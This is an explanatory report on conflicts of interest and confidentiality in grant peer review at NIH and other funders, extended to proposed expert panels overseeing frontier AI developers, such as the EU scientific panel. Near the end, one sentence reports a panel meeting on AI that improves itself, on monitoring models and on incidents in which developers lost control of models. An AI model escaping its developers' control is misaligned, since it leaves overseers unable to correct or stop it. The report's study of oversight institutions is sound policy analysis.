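Personal ties look much worse than shared topics. Hu and Huang (2022), in *Connections and Scientific Grants*, studied the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds basic research and makes many of its final decisions in panels of 13 to 20 people. They identified about 9,000 people who served on these panels between 2014 and 2020. They counted a researcher as connected to a panelist if the two had worked on the same grant before.

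Connected researchers won more than twice as many grants when their contact was on a panel that year. The effect was much smaller in other years and almost disappeared when the contact sat on a panel for a different field or type of grant. Connected winners published about as many papers in total as unconnected winners, but after the award they had 9 percent fewer first-authored papers and 15 percent fewer citations to those papers.

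The public data covered only successful applications, so connected researchers might have won more just because they applied more often in years when they had a friend on the panel. This seems unlikely to explain much, because applications are due in March and the foundation settles the panel only days before it meets in July or August. The weaker records also suggest that the panels held people they knew to a lower standard, although first authorship partly depends on seniority.

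China's panels also rotate faster than NIH's. A panelist can't judge the same type of grant in the same department for more than two years in a row, and no institution can have more than one person on such a panel. Hu and Huang still found favoritism, perhaps because new panelists also have friends among the applicants.

Under NIH's three-year rule on joint grant applications, many of the connected panelists in China would have had to leave the room. This could explain much of the difference between the two studies, because Li examined a system that had already removed the kind of tie Hu and Huang measured.

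British evidence on friendly reviewers is similar. Jerrim and de Vries (2020), in *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?*, analyzed about 15,000 reviews of 4,000 proposals to the Economic and Social Research Council, which let applicants nominate some of their reviewers. The nominated reviewers were too generous, and their scores didn't correlate with those of independent reviewers. A good review from one of them still greatly improved a proposal's chances. Applicants presumably nominated people who knew their work well, so these reviews should have been among the most useful if knowledge were all that mattered.

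### How much do reviewers agree?

Before worrying about small biases, we should know how consistent reviewers are. Jerrim and de Vries found a correlation of only 0.2 between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal. At that level of agreement, the average scores of two separate three-person panels would have a correlation of about 0.43, and each panel would need about 16 reviewers to reach 0.8. Jerrim and de Vries also found that a single negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55 percent to about 25 percent, even if the other reviewers liked it.

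NIH reviewers don't seem to do better. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) reproduced the NIH process with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real applications. NIH had funded all of the applications, some only after revision, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The reviewers didn't agree on the applications' quality in either their scores or their written comments, or on how many weaknesses should lead to a particular score.

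This was a hard test because NIH eventually funded all 25 applications. Reviewers who can easily tell a good application from a terrible one may still disagree about which of two good ones is better. But NIH now funds such a small share of applications that most of its difficult decisions are between good ones.

Discussion doesn't necessarily help. The same research group found earlier that meetings amplify disagreements between panels, possibly because the members of each panel persuade one another and so end up further from other panels. Heyard, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential of a Bayesian ranking as an alternative to consensus*, studied a European Union grant program and found that the scores reviewers gave before their consensus meetings weren't useful for predicting which proposals would be funded. They still recommended using individual scores to drop the weakest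 proposals, so that meetings could spend more time on the rest. NIH's current cut goes much further and must remove many applications that aren't weak.

Scores are also poor predictors of how productive a funded project will be. Grens, in *NIH Grant Reviews Don't Predict Success*, reported on a 2016 study that found little relationship between the scores of funded NIH projects and their later publications and citations. Franzoni and colleagues, summarizing this study and an earlier analysis of NIH data, concluded that panels can identify the very best proposals but are weak at ranking those near the funding cutoff.

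With this much noise, which reviewers an applicant happens to get probably matters more than whether one of them works on the same topic. Adding reviewers reduces the noise because their random errors tend to cancel out, but it doesn't reduce a bias they all share. If everyone on a small field's panel benefits when that field gets more money, the average score from ten of them will be more consistent than the average from three, but just as inflated.

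### Shared topics, personal ties and rivalry

| Study | What counted as close | How close reviewers treated applicants | Was their judgment better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Reviewer had cited the applicant | More favorably | Yes |
| Franzoni and colleagues | Reviewer's papers resembled the proposal | Too favorably when they liked it | Yes |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Reviewer's expertise was close to the proposal | More harshly | Unknown |
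| Gallo and colleagues | Reviewer claimed expertise on the topic | More harshly | Unknown |
| Hu and Huang | Panelist had shared a grant with the researcher | More favorably | Apparently not |
| Jerrim and de Vries | Applicant had nominated the reviewer | More favorably | No |

Working on the same topic as the applicant seems to make reviewers better informed and sometimes stricter. A personal tie makes them more generous, but these studies found no sign that they judge better. NIH's rules handle this fairly sensibly by barring collaborators but allowing reviewers who only work in the same area.

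None of these researchers measured direct rivalry, and rivals are the people NIH's rules are most likely to let through. Scientists racing to answer the same question often cite each other, so they would have counted as related in Li's data, along with admirers. Her average could therefore hide large biases both for and against applicants.

Suppose B is −20 in the model, so a rival recommends only projects worth more than 80. The committee funds 20 projects with an average value of 90 and gains 600, the same as with a friendly reviewer whose B is +20. If half of the reviewers are friends and half are rivals, the average bias is zero, but the committee still loses a quarter of the 800 it could have gained with unbiased experts, because it funds some weak projects reviewed by friends and rejects some good ones reviewed by rivals.

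In the dissertation *Expert decision-making in research funding*, Stanaj, one of Franzoni's co-authors, recommends choosing evaluators carefully and balancing specialists with people who have other perspectives. In a small field, where most specialists are the applicant's friends or rivals, this could mean asking them to point out fatal flaws, which they seem to be good at, and having someone from a neighboring field question their enthusiasm. A rival's criticism needs the same questioning, because the experts whose negative judgments were reliable weren't necessarily competing with the applicant.

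## How well do NIH panels keep applications confidential?

A rival who reviews an application may score it fairly but still learn what the applicant plans to do next. NIH's confidentiality rules forbid reviewers to use or share what they read, and forbid applicants to contact their reviewers.

### What a leak is worth

The main advantage of reading a competitor's unpublished idea is a head start. A reviewer can begin the work immediately, while the applicant waits months for a decision. Preliminary results also show which approaches work, so the reviewer can avoid some failed experiments. This advantage shrinks once the applicant publishes. But at a success rate of about 13 percent, roughly seven in eight applicants show a panel their plans and get no money to carry them out, while a better-funded reviewer might be able to pursue them. Some applications also describe a method or compound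 that the applicant hasn't patented yet.

Reviewers' names and scores are more useful to the applicant than to a rival. An applicant who learns before the meeting which assigned reviewer gave the worst score knows whom to persuade. A disappointed applicant who learns this after the meeting knows whom to punish when it is the applicant's turn to review.

### The rules

Reviewers must sign a confidentiality certification before they can open anything in NIH's online system. NIH's rules, last updated in May 2025, bar them from sharing applications or meeting materials, giving anyone else access to the system, telling outsiders what the panel said, or using what they read for their own or anyone else's benefit.

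Applicants and their institutions may not contact reviewers about an application or send them data. They have to go through the scientific review officer (SRO) instead. Ordinary professional contact can continue, so an applicant and a reviewer may sit together at a conference dinner while the application is pending, as long as they don't discuss the review.

Several laws also limit public access to review meetings and applications. NIH closes the meetings under the Government in the Sunshine Act. The Privacy Act bars the agency from releasing applications and summary statements without the applicant's written consent, except to outside experts for review. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure, and NIH has told applicants to mark such material in their applications.

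The legal threat to a reviewer who leaks is weaker than it looks. The certification cites a statute that makes it a crime to lie to the federal government, punishable by up to five years in prison. The statute clearly applies to a reviewer who signs while planning to share applications. It applies less clearly to one who signs in good faith and decides to leak a month later, because the promise wasn't a lie when they made it.

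Two other laws punish the disclosure itself. Under the Trade Secrets Act, an employee who reveals trade secrets can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year, and the Privacy Act allows fines of up to $5,000. But NIH lists these among the rules for federal employees, and most study section members aren't federal employees.

### What NIH can do to a reviewer who leaks

If a reviewer breaks confidentiality, NIH can tell their employer, end their service on panels, and refer the case to its own management investigators or to the HHS inspector general. It can also ask HHS to debar the reviewer, which cuts them off from all federal funding. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *Important information for reviewers of federal grants* (2022) warned faculty that a referral to the inspector general can lead to criminal penalties.

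*NIH Has Acted To Protect Confidential Information Handled by Peer Reviewers* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2020) gives the best count of how often NIH has used these powers, through November 2019.

| Action | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviewers marked "Do Not Use" because of a confidentiality breach | 77 |
| Reviewers dismissed who had both leaked and hidden foreign ties (since February 2018) | 10 |
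| Study sections dissolved for collusion | 2 |
| Referrals to the inspector general that involved a breach by a reviewer (since January 2018) | 2 |
| Reviewers referred for suspension or debarment | 1 |

A "Do Not Use" mark stops SROs from putting someone on a panel until NIH removes the mark, so the usual penalty for a known leak was losing a job that pays very little. Employers can impose much harsher penalties. At least two institutions fired faculty members who had leaked applications, and others temporarily barred leakers from leading NIH grants.

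### The 60 applications that NIH reviewed twice

In 2017 NIH disclosed a breach of confidentiality on one of its panels and had 60 applications reviewed again, according to Loma Linda University's *NIH moves to punish researchers who violate confidentiality in proposal reviews* (2018), which summarized a report in *Science*. *Misconduct in proposal review process*, in the Brazilian research magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*, describes 60 suspected breaches, but that figure seems to be a misreading of the number of applications.

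All 60 applications had gone to the same panel in one round, and its members had little experience with NIH's standards. Applicants had found out their preliminary scores and the names of their assigned reviewers before the meeting. In the most serious violations, applicants offered panel members favors in return for good reviews. In one case, an NIH employee on the panels' support staff improperly changed a score.

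Richard Nakamura, then CSR's director, said the effect of these attempts was "sufficiently ambiguous" that NIH had to redo the reviews. He didn't explain how the information got out or name anyone involved. He hoped to publicize several cases within months because he thought publicity would deter violations.

This may have been one of the two study sections that NIH dissolved, one in 2017 and one in 2018. The inspector general attributed both closures to "systemic collusion among the reviewers" and noted that new reviewers reassessed every application. A second review can correct a corrupted score, but it doesn't help applicants whose ideas have already reached a competitor, and it lets a second panel read those ideas.

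### MD Anderson

The best-documented leaks of applications came from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. *In FBI’s sights* (Kolata, 2019), a *New York Times* investigation, described a scientist there who emailed researchers in China an application he had received as an NIH reviewer, writing, "Here is the bones and meet of what you want." Another scientist there forwarded an application about mitochondrial DNA mutations in tumors to a contact in China and added, "Please keep it to yourself."

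Nobody on the review panels seems to have caught this. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The U.S. Is Purging Chinese Americans From Top Cancer Research* traced the case to an FBI investigation of possible theft from the center. In 2017 a federal grand jury subpoenaed five years of some employees' emails, and the center then let the FBI search 23 employees' accounts. In June 2018 the center agreed to let the FBI share what it found with NIH. NIH then sent the center five letters, one for each scientist it wanted investigated.

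NIH gave MD Anderson 30 days to respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Texas cancer center ousts 3 Chinese scientists over data theft concerns* (2019). The center had received $148 million in NIH grants the year before, which gave it a strong reason to cooperate. A CNN story on WRAL TechWire reported that the center's internal reports found unauthorized sharing of grant materials and, in a few cases, possible grounds for prosecution.

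Administrators told Kolata that three of the five scientists had resigned and one had retired by November 2019. The fifth scientist's violations may not have been serious enough for dismissal. Hou wrote in *Three Researchers Ousted from MD Anderson* that by the end of May the center had cleared the last researcher still under investigation.

It's much less clear how much the leaks harmed the applicants. None of these accounts identifies a project that someone in China copied from a leaked application. Copying would be hard to prove even with the emails, since a laboratory that wanted the application was probably working on something similar.

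### Getting help with reviews

One of the five MD Anderson scientists was Xifeng Wu, an epidemiologist who had worked there for 27 years. She admitted sharing NIH applications with colleagues in the United States, but said she did it to cope with her workload. Office administrators and junior researchers downloaded and printed applications for her and typed and edited drafts of her reviews. The center's compliance chief concluded that this broke its ethics policies and that she had failed to disclose paid work in China, though *Bloomberg Businessweek* found that he had offered no proof that anyone paid her. Nobody accused her of giving China any proprietary information.

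Lynn Goldman, a public health dean at George Washington University, told the magazine that older faculty see help with confidential reviews as "part of the mentoring process." She thought it was probably wrong but not a grave offense. If she is right about how common it is, the most frequent breach of NIH's rules is probably one that the people involved don't consider a leak. *NIH Cracks Down on Peer Review Breaches* (2019), a notice from the Texas medical school UTMB, listed asking others to write reviews and sharing applications without the SRO's permission among the problems that had recently come to light.

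A junior colleague who helps with a review learns from it, and usually works under someone who can hold them to the rules. But they haven't signed anything, and NIH doesn't know they are helping, so it can't check them for conflicts of interest. A postdoctoral researcher in the reviewer's laboratory might, for example, be the applicant's closest competitor.

In 2023 NIH barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyze applications or write critiques. In the notice (NOT-OD-23-149), quoted by the nonprofit SSTI, NIH reasoned that nobody can guarantee where the data will be "sent, saved, viewed, or used" once a reviewer uploads an application to an AI tool. NIH also decided to revise its confidentiality agreement so that reviewers would know about the ban when they signed.

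That reasoning applies best to commercial services running on someone else's computers. NIH could avoid most of the risk by running a model itself and not keeping the text, but the ban, as SSTI quoted it, covers generative AI in general. Perhaps NIH also wants reviewers to form their own opinions, though the quoted explanation is only about confidentiality.

NIH will have trouble enforcing the ban because it can record that a reviewer downloaded an application, but not that the reviewer pasted it into a chatbot at home. A reviewer with ten applications to read has the same motive Wu described, and asking a chatbot is easier than asking a colleague and less likely to be discovered.

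### How NIH checks reviewers beforehand

NIH could try to keep likely leakers off its panels. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Vetting Peer Reviewers at NIH's Center for Scientific Review* (2019) examined the vetting for standing study sections. CSR checked scientific ability thoroughly and asked for two references. Its guidelines suggested that SROs look for legal or moral problems on the first page of Google results. SROs also checked for "Do Not Use" marks, which identify only people NIH already knows about.

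The inspector general was most concerned about foreign governments that encourage reviewers to leak. CSR vetted almost all reviewers the same way, whether or not they had foreign ties. It required a special justification only for reviewers based outside North America, mostly because of travel costs. Only 0.6 percent of reviewers worked at foreign institutions. Most of the scientists NIH was worried about worked at American institutions and hadn't disclosed their foreign jobs or grants, so their CVs wouldn't have revealed those ties.

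NIH staff replied that SROs are scientists, not investigators. From its experience with about 250 scientists of concern, NIH estimated that a preliminary background check took around ten hours. Checking all 27,000 reviewers would take about 270,000 hours, and NIH said it would need more than 100 extra full-time staff. The inspector general suggested giving extra scrutiny only to some nominees, such as those who would review applications with lucrative commercial uses, and NIH agreed.

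A background check is a sensible compromise, but it is best at identifying people with past problems. It would do little to identify an honest scientist who later reads an application that solves a problem their own laboratory is stuck on.

### How NIH finds leaks

NIH relies mainly on reviewers to report one another. SROs tell panels, "If you see something, say something," and CSR now has a public mailbox for concerns about review, according to Reed. NIH staff told the inspector general that reviewers have a stake in keeping applications private because their own applications go through the same process.

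Panel members can notice some violations more easily than others. They may well hear about an applicant who is lobbying reviewers, or notice that a colleague already knows the scores, but they can't see an email that another reviewer sends from the office. In 2019, the training for reviewers also had no examples of suspicious behavior, and only new reviewers had to attend the briefing before the meeting. The inspector general recommended regular training for all reviewers, and CSR has since added online integrity training.

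NIH has also built the Forensics Dashboard, which shows who downloaded an application, a score or a critique, and when. In 2019 NIH was using it on a limited basis and considering whether it could detect breaches as they happened. The dashboard can narrow the list of suspects once a leak is known, but it is less useful for discovering one, because reviewers are supposed to download applications.

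In an undated notice from 2009 or earlier, NIH reported that its electronic review system had released application information. NIH found no evidence that anyone had misused the information.

Many of the known cases came from outside peer review. Lauer (2021), who oversaw NIH's outside grants, reported in *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes* that NIH had contacted 93 institutions about 214 scientists in its investigations of foreign ties since 2016. Law enforcement had referred 75 of the scientists, institutions had reported 56 themselves, and the other 83 came to light in other ways, such as through anonymous tips or NIH staff who noticed discrepancies in publications.

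Most of these cases did not involve leaked applications. Of the 214 scientists, 147 had failed to disclose foreign grants and 119 had failed to disclose foreign talent programs, which pay scientists to work or share expertise abroad. Lauer mentioned one scientist who sent applications to China after signing a promise not to share them, but none of the four detailed case studies in the summary is about peer review.

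Mervis (2020) reported in *Fifty-four scientists have lost their jobs as a result of NIH probe* that about 5 percent of the 189 scientists then under investigation had violated peer review rules. That is about nine people, close to the ten confirmed cases in the inspector general's report. Those ten had leaked scores, critiques or applications, and some had given colleagues their NIH passwords. Two of the ten had been selected for China's Thousand Talents program.

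### How common are leaks?

The inspector general asked NIH for the total number of breaches, but NIH couldn't provide it because of limitations in its data. NIH doesn't seem to have published a total since.

The 77 reviewers marked "Do Not Use" are about 0.3 percent of the 27,000 who serve in a year. The marks probably built up over several years, which would make the yearly rate of known breaches lower. The 77 include only reviewers who were caught. If NIH catches half of all leakers, there were about 150, but if it catches one in 50, there were almost 4,000. The published figures don't show which is closer.

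The foreign-influence investigations give another rough estimate. Slightly more than half of the 189 scientists had reviewed for NIH in the previous two years, so about 100 reviewers came under close scrutiny, and in some cases investigators read their email. If the nine or so people who broke the review rules were all among these reviewers, the rate was close to one in ten, far above 0.3 percent. That must overstate the rate among reviewers in general, since NIH was already suspicious of these people and may have suspected some of them because of the leak. But it suggests that investigators find more violations when they look harder.

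The investigations also focused mainly on China. Over 90 percent of Lauer's cases involved activities there, and 82 percent of the scientists in the 2020 count were Asian. Lauer said this was because Chinese recruitment programs target Asian scientists. Critics saw ethnic profiling, and *Bloomberg Businessweek* cited a study of US economic espionage prosecutions in which defendants with Chinese names were almost twice as likely as others never to be convicted of a serious crime. The figures provide very little information about leaks between American laboratories, because nobody has conducted a comparable investigation of those.

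By November 2019, NIH had found potentially substantiated allegations of undisclosed foreign ties against 207 researchers, 129 of whom had recently served as reviewers. It marked 47 of the 129 "Do Not Use" and didn't respond when the inspector general asked about the other 82. Some of them may have had minor disclosure problems that didn't affect their reviewing, but NIH could have explained that to the inspector general.

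Both inspector general reports also left out special emphasis panels, which now account for more than half of CSR's meetings and handle most small fields. Because NIH often withholds these panels' individual rosters, outsiders would find it harder to notice that a leak had come from one of them.

### The leak that leaves no evidence

Investigators found the MD Anderson leaks because the scientists used their work email accounts. A reviewer who quietly tries a promising experiment from an application leaves no such record, and may not even be sure where the idea came from. The applicant may see a competitor publish the same idea, but competitors often have the same idea independently, and the applicant doesn't know who reviewed the application.

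NIH's rules prohibit reviewers from breaking confidentiality, but in practice compliance depends on the reviewer's conscience. The risk of a breach is probably highest in small fields, where more of the reviewers are the applicant's rivals.

The risk of misuse also rises with the number of readers. Suppose each panel member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing a particular application. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 3 percent on a panel of 33 and 0.3 percent on a panel of three. Larger panels average out more of the noise in scores, but they also give more people access to each idea, including many who won't read the application closely enough to improve the review.

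To help prevent leaks, NIH's system blocks reviewers from opening applications they have reported a conflict with, and in 2019 NIH was planning to require two-factor authentication. NIH also recommended limiting reviewers' ability to download and print applications, according to Kolata. But most other protections take effect only after someone notices a leak. Until then, NIH relies on tens of thousands of people to honor the confidentiality agreements they signed.

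Scientists still submit their best ideas to NIH, but this is weak evidence that their work is rarely stolen. NIH is by far the largest source of money for this kind of research, so a scientist who doesn't trust its reviewers has few other places to apply. Most reviewers probably are honest, though, since they depend on NIH for their careers and on their colleagues for their reputations.

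## Would rotation and recusal keep an AI review panel independent of the companies it reviews?

A study section for AI would be a panel of outside scientists who judge the plans of a company that builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The panel might decide whether the company's plan for a large training run was safe enough to go ahead. Later, it might check the company's own assessment of the model's risks or advise on whether to release the model.

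As in grant review, the company would know far more about the proposal than anyone on the panel, and the most useful evidence would be unpublished. But a study section ranks about 50 applications against one another, while an AI panel might have only one submission and would have to judge whether the model was safe enough, which ranking can't determine. Mistakes could also be more serious. When a study section overrates a weak project, NIH loses the grant money, but nobody can undo the harm if a released model helps someone build a weapon.

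### Who picks the evaluators?

Recent US proposals would bring in outsiders, though mostly through organizations that the companies hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, listed five elements for a federal law, including outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wants government agencies, or organizations they license, to do the testing, and the government to be able to block both releases and internal training. The embedded evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices. Anthropic is already giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

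The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations." Each company with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would have to retain one for continuous assessment. Congress's audit office would report every year on how independent the evaluators were from the industry.

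Somewhat smaller developers would also need a yearly audit. The bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), would bar a company from hiring an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, and would require the audit report to list the staff's conflicts of interest.

Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft bill of its own, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a license (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" (quoted in Hashim 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals would address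 some of the other complaints.

Massachusetts may require independent AI evaluators before Congress does. Its Senate passed such a requirement in July, but the House version has no AI provisions, and the chambers have until January 5 to agree (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Developers would hire the evaluators themselves for an assessment every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

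Under both federal bills, a company could pay its auditor or evaluator but couldn't make the fee depend on the result. That removes the most direct incentive to write a favorable report, but the evaluator would still want to be hired again. An evaluator that earns equal fees from five developers would lose nothing this year by writing a harsh report about one of them. If that client hired someone else next year, though, the evaluator would lose a fifth of its income, and the other four clients would know why. Licensing limits how lenient a replacement can be, but a company could still choose the most lenient licensed evaluator.

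NIH avoids this problem because applicants neither choose nor pay their reviewers. An AI panel could do the same, whatever its rules on rotation and recusal.

### Nine professors and one company

To see what NIH's conflict rules would do, imagine that a government recruits nine professors who know frontier AI well and asks them to judge one company's plan to train a new model. Each has a different tie:

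| The professor's tie | Under NIH's 2026 guidance for grants |
|---|---|
| Works at the company one day a week | Must leave |
| Earned $15,000 as its consultant last year | Must leave |
| Wrote a paper two years ago with a leader of the training run | Must leave |
| Supervised, until six years ago, the PhD of the person who runs its safety tests | Must leave, under the 10-year limit for advisers |
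| Runs a laboratory with a $200,000 research grant from the company | Can probably stay |
| Runs a laboratory that gets $50,000 a year in free use of its models | Can probably stay |
| Has three former students on its staff, none with a major role in this model | Can stay |
| Hopes to work there after leaving the panel, but hasn't interviewed | Can stay |
| Earns $20,000 a year consulting for a rival company | Can stay |

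Five professors remain, enough to meet the legal minimum of three reviewers for a grant application, but few people would call them independent. The federal regulation alone would let the former supervisor stay as a sixth, because its limit for past students is three years, which NIH's guidance extends to 10.

NIH's $10,000 limit covers benefits to the reviewer, such as fees and stock. It doesn't clearly cover a company's grant to a university, or free computing for a professor's students. A careful scientific review officer (SRO) could still exclude both of the supported professors, because a reasonable person might doubt their impartiality, which would leave three people. If the SRO also applied the stricter rule for contract proposals, under which a tie to one competitor usually bars a reviewer from the whole meeting, the rival's consultant would also be excluded. Only the professor with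 three former students at the company and the one who wants a job there would remain.

The result also depends on who counts as having a major role. A grant application names a few such people, while hundreds may work on a frontier model. If the rule covered only the leaders named in the plan, a company could reduce the number of conflicts by naming fewer leaders. If it covered the whole staff, it would exclude many professors who have trained PhD students in machine learning, because the companies hire so many of those students.

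### How many academics have no ties?

A real recruiter could do better than this by looking for professors with fewer connections. How much better depends on how common the connections are, and the evidence on that is thin and old. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla traced the funding of computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funders they could identify had taken money from large technology companies. Their list included many companies that don't build frontier models, so the share funded by any one frontier developer would be lower, though professors can also have ties other than funding.

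No good figure is available, so the table uses several. It assumes 200 qualified academics, five companies, and a one-in-three chance that a qualified person agrees to serve. It also assumes that having a tie to one company doesn't change the chance of having a tie to another.

| Share with a tie to each company | Available to review one company | Available to review all five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 39 |
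| 20% | 53 | 22 |
| 40% | 40 | 5 |
| 60% | 27 | fewer than 1 |

Finding nine reviewers for one company is fairly easy even if most academics have a tie to it. Finding nine who can review all five companies becomes impossible once the share of academics with a tie to each company reaches somewhere between 20 and 40 percent. Someone who consults for one company is probably more likely to consult for another, so ties would be concentrated in fewer people and the numbers in the last column would be somewhat larger. Still, a government would find it much easier to recruit a new panel for each company, as NIH does with special emphasis panels, than to keep one standing panel for the industry.

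If each company had a separate panel, nobody would compare the companies. A panel that saw only one developer's safety tests might accept a weak test because it had never seen a better one.

Very strict screening can also exclude reviewers with useful knowledge. Li found that NIH would have chosen slightly worse projects if panels had ignored what related reviewers knew. In AI, the professors with no ties to any company may know the least about how the newest models work.

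### Why leaving the room works at NIH

Recusal disrupts an NIH panel very little because the panel reviews many applications at each meeting. A reviewer with a conflict on one application out of 50 misses 2 percent of the meeting. If six of 33 members leave, 27 can still vote. If six members of a nine-member AI panel leave and the panel has only one submission, three people make the decision and the other six have nothing else to review.

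An AI panel would also review the same companies repeatedly. If it assessed each company every four months, a reviewer serving a four-year term, as at NIH, would judge the same company 12 times. After four years of meetings with a company's safety staff, that reviewer might start to give them the benefit of the doubt. The same worry is behind HHS's ban on panels reviewing their own members.

The larger difference is in reviewers' incentives. An NIH reviewer competes with applicants for the same money, which can make reviews unfair but also gives the reviewer a reason to look for flaws. A frontier developer's natural rivals work for other frontier developers, and any sensible rule would keep them off the panel, if only to protect the secrets of the company under review.

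Many academics have a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. They may want early access to a model, computing credits, a grant, or jobs for their students. This can influence a reviewer even if the company never makes a threat, because the reviewer knows it will later decide which laboratories get access. NIH applicants have much less to offer reviewers, and NIH, which does control reviewers' funding, is also the agency asking them for honest reviews.

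Rotation may make this worse. A scientist who leaves a study section goes back to a university laboratory and applies to NIH again, but an AI professor who leaves a panel might go to work for a company that the panel reviewed. With shorter terms, reviewers would start thinking about their next job sooner, and NIH's guidance covers them only once they start interviewing or negotiating. A ban on taking a company's money for a year or two after service would help, but reviewers would have to give up consulting fees or a much better-paid job in return for a few days' pay, and many of the best-qualified would refuse.

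### The EU's panel of 60

The European Union already has something like a study section for AI. Its scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the panel up to 60 members, who serve as individuals for two years. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of the European Free Trade Association countries in the EU's single market, with no more than three from any one of these countries.

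The panel's rotation is weaker than NIH's in two ways. The regulation lets the Commission renew a member's term any number of times, although it limits the chair to one renewal, whereas an NIH member must take at least a year off after a term. The EU terms all end together, so in 2028 the Commission could replace everybody and lose all their experience at once, or replace nobody.

Recruitment is slow enough to make reappointing every member tempting. The Commission opened the call on June 16, 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025), closed applications that September, and appointed the members on June 1, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). If the next round took as long, the Commission would have to start it in mid-2027, halfway through the current members' terms.

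During their term, experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule doesn't cover all contracts because anyone who pays for a chatbot has one with its developer. An earlier draft would have required experts to have no conflict of interest, but the Commission narrowed this to independence from providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The narrower rule probably made it possible to find 60 experts.

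Experts must declare their other ties on a form in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). The form covers jobs, consulting, advisory posts and research support from the past five years. Research support includes support to the expert's institution and non-monetary support, which should include free computing. Experts must also list current shareholdings above €10,000 and the relevant interests of their spouses, children and parents. Commission staff can decide that a declared tie doesn't matter, reject the candidate, or keep the expert out of particular discussions and votes.

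These rules would bar only two of the nine professors, the part-time employee and the rival's consultant. The former consultant and the two professors with company support would have to declare those ties and might face restrictions. The form has no specific questions about co-authors, former students or hopes of a future job, but a general question at the end covers anything else that might undermine an expert's independence. The EU's rules are therefore better than NIH's at detecting financial ties but worse at detecting personal relationships. An AI panel would need both sets of rules, but applying both strictly, including NIH's 10-year limit for advisers, could exclude seven of the nine professors.

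The Commission also publishes each member's CV and declaration, so outsiders can check how close a member is to a company. NIH, by contrast, keeps reviewers' recusals secret.

### Who serves on it and what it has done

According to the European Commission, most members work in academia, and others come from public bodies, independent research or civil society. Several have worked in the industry. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI models before their release. The ban on contracts applies to the expert personally and doesn't mention contracts between a developer and the expert's employer, though the form requires experts to declare support of that kind. The AI Office needs people who have tested unreleased models, and a blanket ban would exclude them.

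Ties can also bias reviewers against the companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who sits on the panel, told the newsletter Transformer in October 2026 that people who prioritize safety should leave frontier AI companies. A company under review might object that he had already made up his mind. The declaration form asks about past work representing interests or defending an opinion in the field, and NIH's conflict rules don't list such work. But excluding everyone who has taken a position on AI risk would remove many of the people who have thought hardest about it.

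The field is also small. According to the University of Cambridge, the panel includes three current and two former members of one Cambridge research center, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The panel's chair, Professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is one of them. The center therefore accounts for one panel member in 12.

For most tasks, the Commission can pick a lead expert, called a rapporteur, and two contributors, and it considers conflicts of interest when choosing them. This avoids the problem of recusals emptying a nine-member panel. Even if 24 of the 60 experts had ties to a company, 36 would be available for the three places.

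Recusal is harder to handle in formal votes. The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a serious risk, which takes a majority of all members, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled. If 15 members had to abstain because of ties to the developer, 31 of the other 45 would have to agree, or 69 percent. If 30 abstained, the panel couldn't issue an alert at all. Each recusal therefore has the same effect as a vote against the alert. The panel's rules of procedure could reduce this effect, for example by treating silence as consent. A fairer rule would count only the members allowed to vote.

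An alert isn't binding, and the AI Office has two weeks to act on it or close it. The Commission also appoints the panel's members, can dismiss them and jointly runs the secretariat that manages their conflicts of interest. The panel therefore depends on the authority it advises, much as NIH's panels depend on NIH.

The panel has had only six months to build a record. On October 9, 2026, it held a special meeting about AI that improves itself, how well people can monitor models, and incidents in which developers lost control of them. The Commission hasn't mentioned any alerts on the panel's page, though it might keep an alert confidential while investigating.

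### The UN's panel of 40

The United Nations has a panel with a different job, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals for three years. The Secretary-General nominates them and the General Assembly appoints them, as it did in February 2026 over US objections. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest.

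The panel summarizes research for governments and doesn't judge any company's plans. A biased member could skew a paragraph in a report but couldn't approve a model, so lighter conflict rules are probably adequate. The panel's cap on affiliations would be worth copying in a panel that did review companies, because it limits the influence of any one institution, including a research center.

### The case for rotating experts

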